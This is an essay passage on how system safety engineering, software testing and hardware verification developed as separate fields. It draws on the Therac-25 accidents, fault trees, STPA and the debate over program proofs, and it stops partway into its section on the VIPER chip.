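# Why system safety, software testing and hardware verification kept separate methods, and what their history predicts for AI safety research

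## Three communities that check computer systems

Engineers in system safety, software testing and hardware verification all try to find out whether a computer-based system will go wrong. System safety engineers look for ways a whole system, including its operators, could cause harm, and try to eliminate them through design. Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. Hardware verification engineers check a chip's design against its specification, a precise statement of what the chip must do, before a factory makes the chip.

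The three groups formed at different times and for different customers. System safety came out of American missile and space programmes around 1960. Software testing became a separate trade in the 1970s, as companies and governments came to depend on programs. Hardware verification developed in the 1980s, when chips grew too large for designers to check by eye. Each group has its own conferences and standards, and an engineer can spend a career in one while reading very little from the others. Yet a modern car or hospital pump contains chips and programs and can hurt people, so all three groups may have reason to check it.

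### A machine door

For example, an industrial mixer might have a blade behind a door. An interlock, a device that links the door to the motor, should keep the blade from turning while the door is open. A sensor reports whether the door is closed, and the operator has a start button and a stop button. A small controller reads the sensor and buttons many times a second and turns the motor on or off. One requirement in its specification is that if the controller reads the door as open, the motor must be off after that reading.

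Suppose a programmer writes the controller as two rules. If someone is pressing stop, switch the motor off. Otherwise, if someone is pressing start and the door is closed, switch the motor on. In every other case the motor stays as it was.

A software tester tries the program. When she presses start with the door open, nothing happens. When she closes the door and presses start, the motor runs, and when she presses stop, it stops. Testers also measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. These three tests achieve full coverage, since they run every instruction and take every decision both ways. The program is still dangerous, because if the door opens while the blade is turning, neither rule applies and the motor stays on. Coverage only measures which parts of the existing program have been tested, so it can't reveal a missing rule. Any competent tester would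 think of opening the door mid-run, but the equivalent test is much easier to miss in a program with ten thousand rules.

Now put the same controller on a chip. Before the chip exists, engineers run a software model of it on test inputs, which they call simulation. It is much the same activity as testing, with the same weakness: it covers the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification means proving by mathematics, usually with a computer's help, that a design meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The door controller depends on four yes-or-no quantities (the door, the two buttons, and whether the motor is already running), which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Two of them break the specification. In both, the motor is running, the door is open and nobody is pressing stop; the start button may be up or down. A corrected design sets the motor's next state by one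 formula:

`run := closed and not stop and (start or run)`

If `closed` is false, the right-hand side is false whatever the other three values are, which proves that the motor is off.

Reasoning of this kind began with programs. Silva, Barbosa and Florido (2022), in *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds*, name two pioneers: Robert Floyd, who in 1967 attached logical statements to the connections in a flowchart, and Tony Hoare, who in 1969 extended the idea to program text. Hoare wrote {P} Q {R} for the claim that if P holds before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R holds afterwards. For the door the claim is

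{`closed` = false} `run := closed and not stop and (start or run)` {`run` = false}

Hoare's rule for assignments proves it. If we replace `run` in the condition wanted after the assignment with the expression the program assigns to `run`, we get the condition that must hold beforehand. Here that condition is "`closed and not stop and (start or run)` is false", which follows from `closed` being false.

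With 16 cases, a proof has little advantage over trying every case, but the advantage grows quickly as circuits get larger. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A simulator that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

A system safety engineer starts with the possible injury to the operator's hand. She uses hazard analysis, a systematic search for system states that could lead to harm, and for their causes. The hazard here is a moving blade within reach. A heavy blade may coast for four seconds after the motor loses power. A cleaner in a hurry may tape the sensor down, so that `closed` stays true with the door open. If the mixer is big enough to climb into, a colleague may shut the door and press start while someone is inside. None of these cases involves a controller error, and the proof above still holds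 in all of them.

She would also judge the interlock itself differently. The US military standard for system safety, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), ranks remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design without the hazard. Next is a change that makes the harm milder or rarer, then an engineered device that interrupts the accident, then a warning, and last, signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. McAllister and Turner's slides on an early draft of that standard, *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, list interlocks as an example of engineered devices. The interlock that the tester and the chip engineer both took as given is therefore a third choice, and the safety engineer might ask for a mixer whose blade nobody can reach.

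Any remaining danger gets a grade that combines the severity of the accident with its probability. A lost finger is a permanent partial disability, so its severity is "critical", the second highest of four levels. If the accident is likely at some time in the machine's life, the risk is "serious". An interlock that makes the accident unlikely lowers the risk to "medium", and the risk stays "medium" even if the probability falls below one in a million. Only removing the hazard eliminates the risk, and the Department of Defense does not accept training or warnings as ways to remove it. Before anyone uses the machine, an authorized official must accept the remaining risk on the record.

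### Missiles, spacecraft and system safety

Aircraft makers once relied heavily on trial and error. They flew a design until something failed, repaired it and flew again, which engineers called fly-fix-fly. This worked best with low, slow aircraft, according to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*. Some engineers objected early, including William Stieglitz, whom the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes. He argued in 1946 that manufacturers needed a safety group just as they needed a group for stress or aerodynamics. He also saw that when no accident happens, nobody can prove which design feature prevented it, a problem the field still has.

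Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is both a historian of system safety and a strong partisan of it. Her *Safety III* (2020) puts the US Air Force's losses from 1952 to 1966 at 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 lives. The Air Force blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but it could not explain ballistic missile accidents that way. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests within 18 months of entering service. Each designer had been responsible for the safety of his own part, and many of the problems were in the interfaces between parts. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the Atlas F in under two years, although it had planned to keep the missile for at least ten.

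Its successor, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose contract required a system safety programme, according to Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety*. The Air Force's missile office issued a safety specification for such programmes, BSD Exhibit 62-41. (The Air Force Safety Agency gives its date as both April 1960 and April 1962, but the document's number and the list by McAllister and Turner favour 1962.) A broader Air Force specification followed in 1963, and in 1966 the Department of Defense required safety programmes on all its development contracts. In July 1969 the department published MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the services and, after several revisions, is still the discipline's central text.

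For this community, a failure is a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury or damage, even if every component worked as specified. Its evidence is documented analysis. For example, a safety engineer studying the PAVE LOW helicopter's radar found that a loss of voltage in one circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft, the RF-4C and the A-7D, used the same system, and he checked with their programmes. Commanders quickly barred all three aircraft from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. No aircraft had crashed because of the fault, and the radar might well have passed a test against its specification.

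When the analysis is wrong, crews and bystanders suffer first, and then the government that bought the system. The government therefore had a reason to demand safety work, and it could require that work in the contract. The work was cheap by military standards. The contractor's share on the Navy's F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years, while the Air Force Safety Agency estimates that 66 later safety changes to the same aircraft cost at least $110 million. It is harder to show that the analysis saved aircraft, as Stieglitz had warned. Through 1981 the F-14 had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, and the older F-4, which had no formal safety programme, had 9.52. The agency concedes that the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and conditions of use, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that the programme prevented accidents.

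MIL-STD-882 did not cover software in any detail until March 1984, fifteen years after its first edition. A 1987 update expanded the separate software tasks, but a new edition in 1993 removed them so that engineers would analyse a system's hardware and software together.

### Software testing as a trade

Programmers have always tried out their programs, but few early programmers separated testing from debugging, which means diagnosing and repairing errors. Meerts and Graham, in *The History of Software Testing*, credit Charles Baker of the RAND Corporation with drawing the distinction in 1957. They date the first test team to 1958, when Gerald Weinberg formed one for Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. Testers and safety engineers therefore both worked in American aerospace at around the same time, which makes their later separation a little odd.

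Software testing acquired its own literature in the 1970s. The University of North Carolina held a symposium on program testing at Chapel Hill in June 1972, and William Hetzel published its papers the next year as *Program Test Methods*. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart examined the limits of choosing tests from a program's structure in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*. Glenford Myers's *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) is reputed to be the first book solely about testing.

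Software testers count any difference between what a program does and what it should do as a failure. This includes a misspelt menu but excludes a lethal command that the specification calls for, unless somebody questions the specification. Their evidence is a record of tests and results, with coverage as a rough measure of thoroughness. The field has long known the limits of this evidence. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. By about 1990, leading practitioners described testing as a source of information for managers, who decide how much of it they want.

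That division of labour suits the economics of commercial software. Customers bear the first losses from a fault, usually under a licence that disclaims the seller's liability, and the developer pays for repairs later. Barry Boehm published a curve in 1976 showing that the cost of correcting a fault rises exponentially with delay, so developers have reason to test early. But they can repair most programs after sale, and releasing one with known minor faults is often sensible, whereas the commander of an Atlas missile silo could not accept faults on the expectation of repairing them later.

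Standards followed in the 1980s. In 1983 IEEE, the international engineers' association, published IEEE 829, which set the form of the documents that testers should produce. It covered only the documents, so a team could comply with it and still run weak tests. Also in 1983, the US government issued its own guideline on validation, verification and testing, FIPS 101. IEEE 1012, on plans for verification and validation, came out in 1986.

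### Chips and the price of a mistake

Engineers used computers to design electronics well before they had verification specialists; the Design Automation Conference (DAC) dates from 1964. By the mid-1980s, a processor held hundreds of thousands of transistors, and designers had begun to describe chips as text, in languages such as VHDL and Verilog, instead of drawing them. A simulator can run this text, and other programs can analyze it. Randal Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) presented a compact way to store and compare logical formulas like the one for the door. This method let computers prove properties of many circuits far too large to check case by case.

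Like testers, verification engineers define failure as a mismatch with the specification, but they have to find it before the chip is manufactured. Most of their evidence comes from simulation, again with coverage figures, and proofs cover selected parts of the design. They call a fault they miss an escaped bug. Fixing one in silicon requires new masks, the patterns from which a factory prints a chip. These cost millions of dollars on a modern process, and the corrected chip takes months to arrive. If the chip is already on sale, the maker may have to replace it, because the silicon can't be rewired. The chip maker both decides how much to spend on checking and pays for escaped bugs, which probably explains much of the industry's willingness to pay for proofs.

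The same engineers have standard languages for specifying what a design must do. In the Property Specification Language (PSL), the rule for the door is `always (!closed -> next !run)`, which means that whenever the door is open at one clock tick, the motor is off at the next. A simulator can check for violations of this rule as it runs, and a proof tool can try to prove that the rule holds in every case. In 2005, IEEE standardised PSL as IEEE 1850 and SystemVerilog, a design language with its own notation for such rules, as IEEE 1800.

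### Where each community meets

Early safety engineers formed the International System Safety Society because, by its account, they found other professional bodies insufficiently receptive to their aims. Roger Lockwood of the University of Southern California founded it in December 1963, though the society's history also gives the year as 1962. It started a journal, *Hazard Prevention*, in 1965 and held its first international symposium in 1973.

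SAFECOMP, the European conference on computer safety, came instead from a committee on industrial computing, which set it up in 1979. Bologna (2016), one of the founders, recalled in *CFP*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the founders wanted industry and universities to discuss real problems together, and that academics later came to dominate the programme committee.

Testing researchers have the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA). It began with a 1978 meeting in Fort Lauderdale, according to the dblp bibliography, and has had its present name since 1993. Testing practitioners got their own conference in Washington in 1984. The Design Automation Conference (DAC) covers all kinds of chip design tools. Computer Aided Verification (CAV), which began as a workshop in Grenoble in 1989, is the main meeting on automatic proof for both hardware and software.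 Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD) has concentrated on hardware since 1996.

| Community | Founding documents | Main conferences | Main standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety engineering | BSD Exhibit 62-41 (1962); MIL-STD-882 (1969) | International System Safety Symposium (1973); SAFECOMP (1979) | MIL-STD-882 (1969; edition E, 2012) |
| Software testing | *Program Test Methods* (1973); *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) | ISSTA (1978; present name 1993); Testing Computer Software (1984) | IEEE 829 (1983); FIPS 101 (1983); IEEE 1012 (1986) |
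| Hardware verification | *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) | DAC (1964); CAV (1989); FMCAD (1996) | IEEE 1850, PSL (2005); IEEE 1800, SystemVerilog (2005) |

The safety engineers had a binding standard before they had a symposium, because a single customer could impose one. IEEE standardized the languages in which chip engineers state the properties they check only after those engineers had been meeting for four decades.

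### How a method crosses, or fails to

Method transfer means that one community knowingly adopts a method from another. It usually leaves evidence, such as a citation, a contract or an engineer who changed employers. NASA's adoption of system safety left this kind of evidence, although the method moved between two industries within one discipline. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer, a pioneer of aviation safety, and modelled much of its new programme on the Air Force's. Leveson adds that many of the same engineers and companies worked on both. She writes that after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA hired safety engineers from nuclear power, who brought their own method with them, and that it replaced much of the older practice. This method estimates the probability of an accident from a model of the events leading up to it. Leveson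 thinks the change was a step backwards.

Parallel invention occurs when two communities develop much the same method without using each other's work. Historians can easily mistake it for transfer between communities because the results look alike. In mutation testing, for example, a tester plants small errors in a program to see whether the tests catch them. Meerts and Graham trace the method to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, titled *Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs*. Circuit engineers already used the term "fault diagnosis", which makes a link plausible but doesn't establish that Lipton took the method from them.

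Communities also sometimes do without a method that might have helped them because they don't know about it. Cold War secrecy kept much of system safety within a small circle of engineers and companies, and Leveson writes that it remains largely unknown outside the United States. In other cases a community has good reason not to adopt a method, as aircraft designers did with the nuclear industry's approach. Nuclear engineers relied on shutting a reactor down and containing what might leak, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of shutting down.

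Telling these apart takes the same four questions in every case.

- What was available at the time? A theorem in a journal is a different thing from a tool that an engineer can run on Monday morning, and years may lie between them.
- Who knew of it? Citations and committee lists help here, and so do the careers of individual engineers.
- What would it have cost to adopt? The price of a tool is often the small part. A proof about the door needs somebody to write the specification as a formula, and hazard analysis needs somebody with the standing to ask for a different mixer.
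- What finally moved it, or blocked it? Candidates include an accident, an expensive recall, a clause in a contract, a regulator's decision and a single well-placed recruit.

Any set of documented cases will make the spread of methods between communities look more common than it was. Engineers who adopt a method from another community write papers about it, while those who never heard of it, or looked at it briefly and did not adopt it, mostly write nothing.

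## The Therac-25 accidents and the case for a separate software safety

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its maker, the Canadian state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits and the files of regulators in both countries. The account has gaps because there was no official accident investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, and little is on record about how AECL developed the software. AECL had analysed the machine's safety before the accidents and had also done at least some testing of the software, but it found none of the faults that later hurt people.

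### From interlocks to software

The Therac-25 accelerates electrons to treat tumours. For a tumour near the skin, it aims the electrons directly at the patient, and magnets spread the beam. For a deeper tumour, the electrons strike a metal target and produce X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens out the beam. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs about a hundred times the electron beam current. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. It also has a position with only a mirror, used for aiming with ordinary light while the beam is supposed to be off. If the machine fires at X-ray current while the target and filter are out of the way, the full electron beam hits the patient directly.

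AECL and a French partner had built the older Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer, for convenience, to existing accelerators that could run safely without it. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL planned the Therac-25 around computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those safeguards. The same computer positioned the turntable and checked that it was in position.

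One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on Therac-6 code begun in 1972. He left AECL in 1986. When lawyers later questioned AECL's employees, none could say what training or experience he had.

The first patient injured was a woman in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads; a normal treatment is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks later, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, burned another patient. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a small switch on the turntable, redesigned that part, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

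That number influenced how staff in Yakima, Washington, looked for the cause after a patient developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985. They even considered the wires in her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

### Two timing faults

The next accident was in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

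The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared variables. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, one task recorded that data entry was complete. Another had already looked up the beam settings for X-rays and begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time. But after the first of several short delays, a subroutine cleared the flag that controlled this check, so the task missed any correction that began and ended in the rest of the eight seconds. Meanwhile, a third task read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam current was therefore set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons, and no part of the program checked that the two matched.

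The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals at the hospital did not explain. It showed that 6 of the 202 requested units of radiation had been delivered, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops (a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed and fired again as the patient was climbing off the table. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five months later. Simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

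AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing the fault, and the hospital put it back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and found that the error depended on typing speed. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the engineer had to type quickly.

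The second accident at Yakima, in January 1987, had a different cause. While the machine prepared for treatment, one routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. Any value except zero made the program check the turntable. The variable was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at just that moment with the turntable in the mirror position, and the full beam came on. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

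The Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled experiment. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated why his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that the students' odd ways of editing triggered the same bug that had killed people in Texas. In Chicago it only blew fuses, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

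### What AECL had tested

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for the software's test plan, AECL replied that no single plan or report existed. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done a small amount of testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. It seems to have done very little unit testing, which checks each part of a program on its own.

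More hours of ordinary use would not have helped much. The Tyler machine had treated over 500 patients in two years before its first known accident. Ed Miller of the FDA thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment, which is hard to dispute in general. But Borger's students kept triggering the Tyler bug without trying, and a tester who typed as erratically as they did, with an instrument in the beam, would probably have found it. The Yakima fault would have shown up if a tester had run the routine 256 times with the turntable in the wrong place. Testers already knew that errors are common at the limits of what a variable can hold. The failure of AECL's testing is therefore weak evidence about what good testing could have done.

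In 1987 AECL sent the FDA results that appeared to show that its fix for the Tyler bug did not work. The results were misleading because a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

### A fault tree without the software

In March 1983, two years before the first accident, AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes. System safety engineers developed the method for complicated projects such as the Minuteman missile (Leveson, 2003, *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*). An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. The branches end in basic events, such as a broken switch, whose failure rates engineers can look up. If the basic events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate,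 they roughly add if they are small.

For the mixer with the blade behind a door, the top event is that the blade is under power with the door open. This happens only if somebody opens the door during a run, which we might suppose happens once in 100 runs, and the motor fails to stop. The motor may fail to stop because the door sensor sticks (once in 10,000 runs) or because the motor's switch jams (once in 20,000). The OR gate adds these probabilities: 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015. The AND gate multiplies the sum by 0.01, which gives 0.0000015, or about one run in 670,000.

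Suppose the controller is the faulty program from the first section, which had no rule for a door that opens while the blade is turning, so the motor never stops when the door opens. The true figure is then one run in 100, nearly 7,000 times worse than the tree's answer, although every number in the tree is correct. An engineer who knew about the missing rule could add a box for it with a probability of 1, but she would correct the program instead, and an engineer who didn't know about it wouldn't add the box at all.

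AECL's analysis had the same problem. The analysts stated their assumption that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They noted, correctly, that software doesn't wear out, and they attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and random disturbances such as electrical noise. On that basis they gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

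These figures might be sensible for a stray particle flipping the wrong bit in memory, but they don't apply to what happened in Tyler, where the program ran as written. Once Hager had practised the typing, he could produce the fault whenever he liked. The only uncertainty was how often an operator would correct the mode within eight seconds, and nobody could have estimated that without first knowing that it mattered.

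Using one computer for both control and checking also undermined the multiplication of probabilities at a fault tree's AND gates, which requires failures to be independent. If a program both moves the turntable and confirms its position, one design error can defeat both the control and the check. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear plants, where very low accident probabilities depended on barriers that worked on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software invalidated the assumption that the barriers were independent.

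Fault trees are still useful. In 1987, AECL made a new analysis for the FDA, this time including software, but it assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving one rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. They agree, though, that the new fault trees helped show which single errors could hurt somebody. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam.

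### Safety as something other than reliability

Leveson came to software safety through a phone call. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls that she had just joined a computer science department when Marion Moon, a system safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft, phoned about a problem on a torpedo project that he called "software safety". Several of her colleagues had already passed him along, and she told him that she knew nothing about it either. The call illustrates how little system safety and computer science were connected around 1980.

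The 1986 survey *Software Safety: Why, What, and How* argued that software safety deserved research separate from reliability and security. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety concerns whether the system causes a mishap, regardless of whether it meets that specification. Security overlaps with safety because both often require that something never happen. But security research concentrated on malicious people and on protecting information, and the Therac-25 accidents involved no attacker.

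An accident at a chemical reactor in England shows how a reliable system can be unsafe. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers were told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, and the program would have passed a test against its specification.

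Borger's Therac-20 was the reverse, unreliable but safe. It could stop three times in a week, but nobody was hurt because it stopped before the beam came on.

Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but when it does, the pressure may be higher and the damage worse. A machine that shuts itself down at the slightest sign of a fault is safer but treats fewer patients. If engineers count every departure from the specification as the same kind of failure, they may not notice that they are trading one goal for the other.

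Hazard analysis exists to identify requirements that are missing from a specification, such as "never overheat" in the reactor's case. A reliability engineer could object that the problem was just a bad specification, because if it had included that requirement, the accident would have counted as a failure and reliability would have covered safety. This is partly right, but neither a failure rate nor a test against the old specification would prompt anyone to add the requirement.

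The Therac-25 is an awkward example for this argument. Leveson and Turner describe it as unusual because it involved coding errors. They write that most accidents with computers come from requirements that omit something or mishandle some condition. The mistakes in Tyler and Yakima were bugs of the sort that testers look for. The system safety lesson is that the Therac-25 lacked the interlocks that had made one of these bugs harmless in Chicago.

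### What the separation gained and what it cost

Safety is now commonly taught as separate from reliability. One objective of the *Safety engineering* chapter in Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* is for students to understand why critical systems need separate attention to the two. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, lists confusing them among the causes of the accidents. Separating them also let engineers stop trying to perfect the software. The FDA's staff reached that position under pressure in February 1987. The agency demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, and eight days later one of its directors wrote in an internal memo that it was impossible to find every way the software could fail.

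The loss of contact with testers is harder to document. The best evidence concerns the engineers who write requirements. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* (Firesmith, 2006) was a tutorial for them and for safety engineers, and it began by introducing each group to the other's work. Firesmith lists the two groups' separate training, journals, conferences, terms and tools, and asserts that this separation causes poor safety requirements. He cites a British study in which inadequate specification was the main cause of 44% of 34 incidents. The study fits his diagnosis by showing that specifications are often bad, but it does not show that the division between the professions made them bad.

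Closer contact between the disciplines might have improved the 1983 fault tree. AECL's safety analysts excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had dealt with them. They were relying on a result from another discipline, and apparently nobody thought to ask how much testing had been done or what it could establish. A competent tester could have told them that, as a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that an event is rarer than some probability, one needs about three divided by that probability in trials without a single occurrence. If the figure for choosing the wrong mode was a rate per hour, supporting it would have taken about 750 million hours, or some 85,000 years, of faultless running, whereas AECL had 2,700 hours.

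Testers, in turn, needed safety engineers to help them decide what to test and how much. Firesmith gives the example of a requirement that a subway train must not move with a door open more than once in 10,000 trips on average. He notes that such a threshold lets a tester decide when to stop. By the same rule of thumb, showing that the train meets it would take about 30,000 trips without a failure, which a railway could manage. A hazard analysis can also direct testers to the few functions that could kill someone, and civil aviation later made the amount of testing depend on how serious a failure would be.

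The division between the fields is too simple an explanation for the accidents, though. Frank Houston of the FDA remarked that much life-critical software came from small firms that resisted, or did not know, the principles of system safety or software engineering. AECL was not small, but it seems to have practiced little of either.

### STPA on the same machine

By about 2000 Leveson was discouraged, because for twenty years she had watched engineers work hard to apply fault trees and similar methods to systems full of software, with little success. To replace those methods, she developed a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, issues commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a model of the current situation. If that model is wrong, an accident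 can follow even when every part works. AI researchers have since borrowed the method.

An analyst studying the Therac-25 would begin with the losses to be prevented, which include a patient being injured by radiation and a tumour getting too little of it. She would then name the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is a beam at X-ray current reaching the patient without the target and filter in its path. She would restate this hazard as a design constraint: the beam must never come on at X-ray current unless the target and filter are in place.

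Next she draws the control structure. The operator sends a prescription and commands such as "beam on" and "proceed" to the program, which controls the turntable, the magnets and the beam. The turntable's switches and the radiation sensors send feedback to the program, which passes it to the operator's screen. The operator also has the video monitor and the intercom. The drawing should also include the higher levels, where the hospital reports to AECL and AECL reports to the regulators.

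She then goes through the commands and asks how each could be hazardous. STPA has four standard ways. For the program's command to turn on the beam they look like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example on the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The tumour gets no treatment |
| Given when it is dangerous | The beam comes on at X-ray current with the turntable at the mirror |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The beam comes on before the settings match the corrected prescription |
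| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The patient gets less or more than the prescribed dose |

The last step is to look for causes around the loop. The program might turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place because the operator changed the prescription after the program had read it, as in Tyler. The check might not run, as in Yakima, or a switch might report the wrong position, as AECL believed had happened in Hamilton. The operator might press "proceed" after an overdose because the sensors, overloaded by the beam, show almost no dose, and because the machine often stops for trivial reasons. Each scenario suggests a design change or a test, even without an estimate of its probability. One such test is to correct the prescription at every moment during those eight seconds.

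The right scenarios are easy to find when we already know how the patients were hurt. An analyst in 1983 might well have thought of a late correction, but she would hardly have guessed that a counter would roll over at 256. She could have done without that guess, because asking what would happen if the program were wrong about the turntable would have led her to want a device that cut the beam regardless of the program. AECL eventually had to add one. But AECL's second round of fault trees helped lead to the same kind of hardware, so the Therac-25 case doesn't show whether STPA is the better method. Leveson reports that in her experience STPA is more effective, cheaper and easier to use than the older techniques. Since she invented it, her report is a reason to try it on other systems and compare the results.

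### A discipline or a viewpoint

Some safety engineers think that a separate discipline was the wrong remedy. In their 2012 paper *Safety Engineering*, Fowler and Pierce argue that safety work should not be "special and different". They see it as one viewpoint on systems engineering, applied with as much rigour as the risk requires. Systems engineering is the general practice of designing a whole system so that its parts work together. They think that common practice, which standards encourage in some industries, has reduced safety assessment to a narrow study of reliability, and that good systems engineering would correct much of this. Not everyone at the symposium shared this view. The volume of its papers, edited by Dale, also contains Audrey Canning's "The Need for a Community for System and Functional Safety Professionals".

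Fowler and Pierce agree with Leveson that the mistake was to treat safety as reliability. They quote her reply to them that until recently system safety had always been part of the system engineering group, and that the interaction had faded "over time and with ignorance". She wanted safety to be a separate question from reliability, but she did not argue that the people who ask it should work apart from the designers. The American military made a similar choice in 1993 when it dropped separate software tasks from its safety standard.

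People still disagree about how far safety work extends. In her white paper, Leveson insists that it is more than system engineering, and quotes NASA's Jerome Lederer, who in 1968 included the attitudes of designers, the interest of top management, and the effect of the legal system on accident investigations. The Therac-25 accidents support his view. AECL had no procedure for following up reports of accidents, and better system engineering alone would not have corrected that. After the first overdose in Tyler, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL staff told him that they knew of no others, although AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton eight months earlier.

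A separate safety body would not necessarily have corrected it either. In February 1986 AECL wrote to the hospital in Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused the patient's burn, and gave two pages of technical reasons. At the end of the letter, AECL assured the hospital that the matter had gone to the company's Hazards Committee.

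## The VIPER chip and the dispute over what counts as proof

AECL's safety analysts trusted that testing had removed the errors from the Therac-25's program. Some computer scientists at the time thought that only a mathematical proof could justify such trust, and others doubted that even a proof could. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read the proofs.

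### Proofs that nobody reads

The argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues and, if they find it convincing, writes it up for referees to read. Other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. This process exposes errors, though sometimes late. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and his colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who reached contradictory results through long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the Americans. A written proof is therefore only one step towards confidence in a theorem, which also depends on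 other mathematicians checking and using the proof.

Mathematicians read, correct and build on one another's proofs, but nobody does this with program verifications. Verifying even a small program may take dozens of pages of routine substitutions that contain no ideas a colleague might want to borrow. A programmer therefore has to accept a verification on faith or ignore it.

Defenders of verification answered that one could prove small components, whose proofs people do read, and then combine them. De Millo and colleagues replied that real software isn't made of neat components. They cited an estimate that more than half of the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages. Specifications can be as long as the programs. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. Specifications also change constantly, so a proof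 about yesterday's program may not hold for today's.

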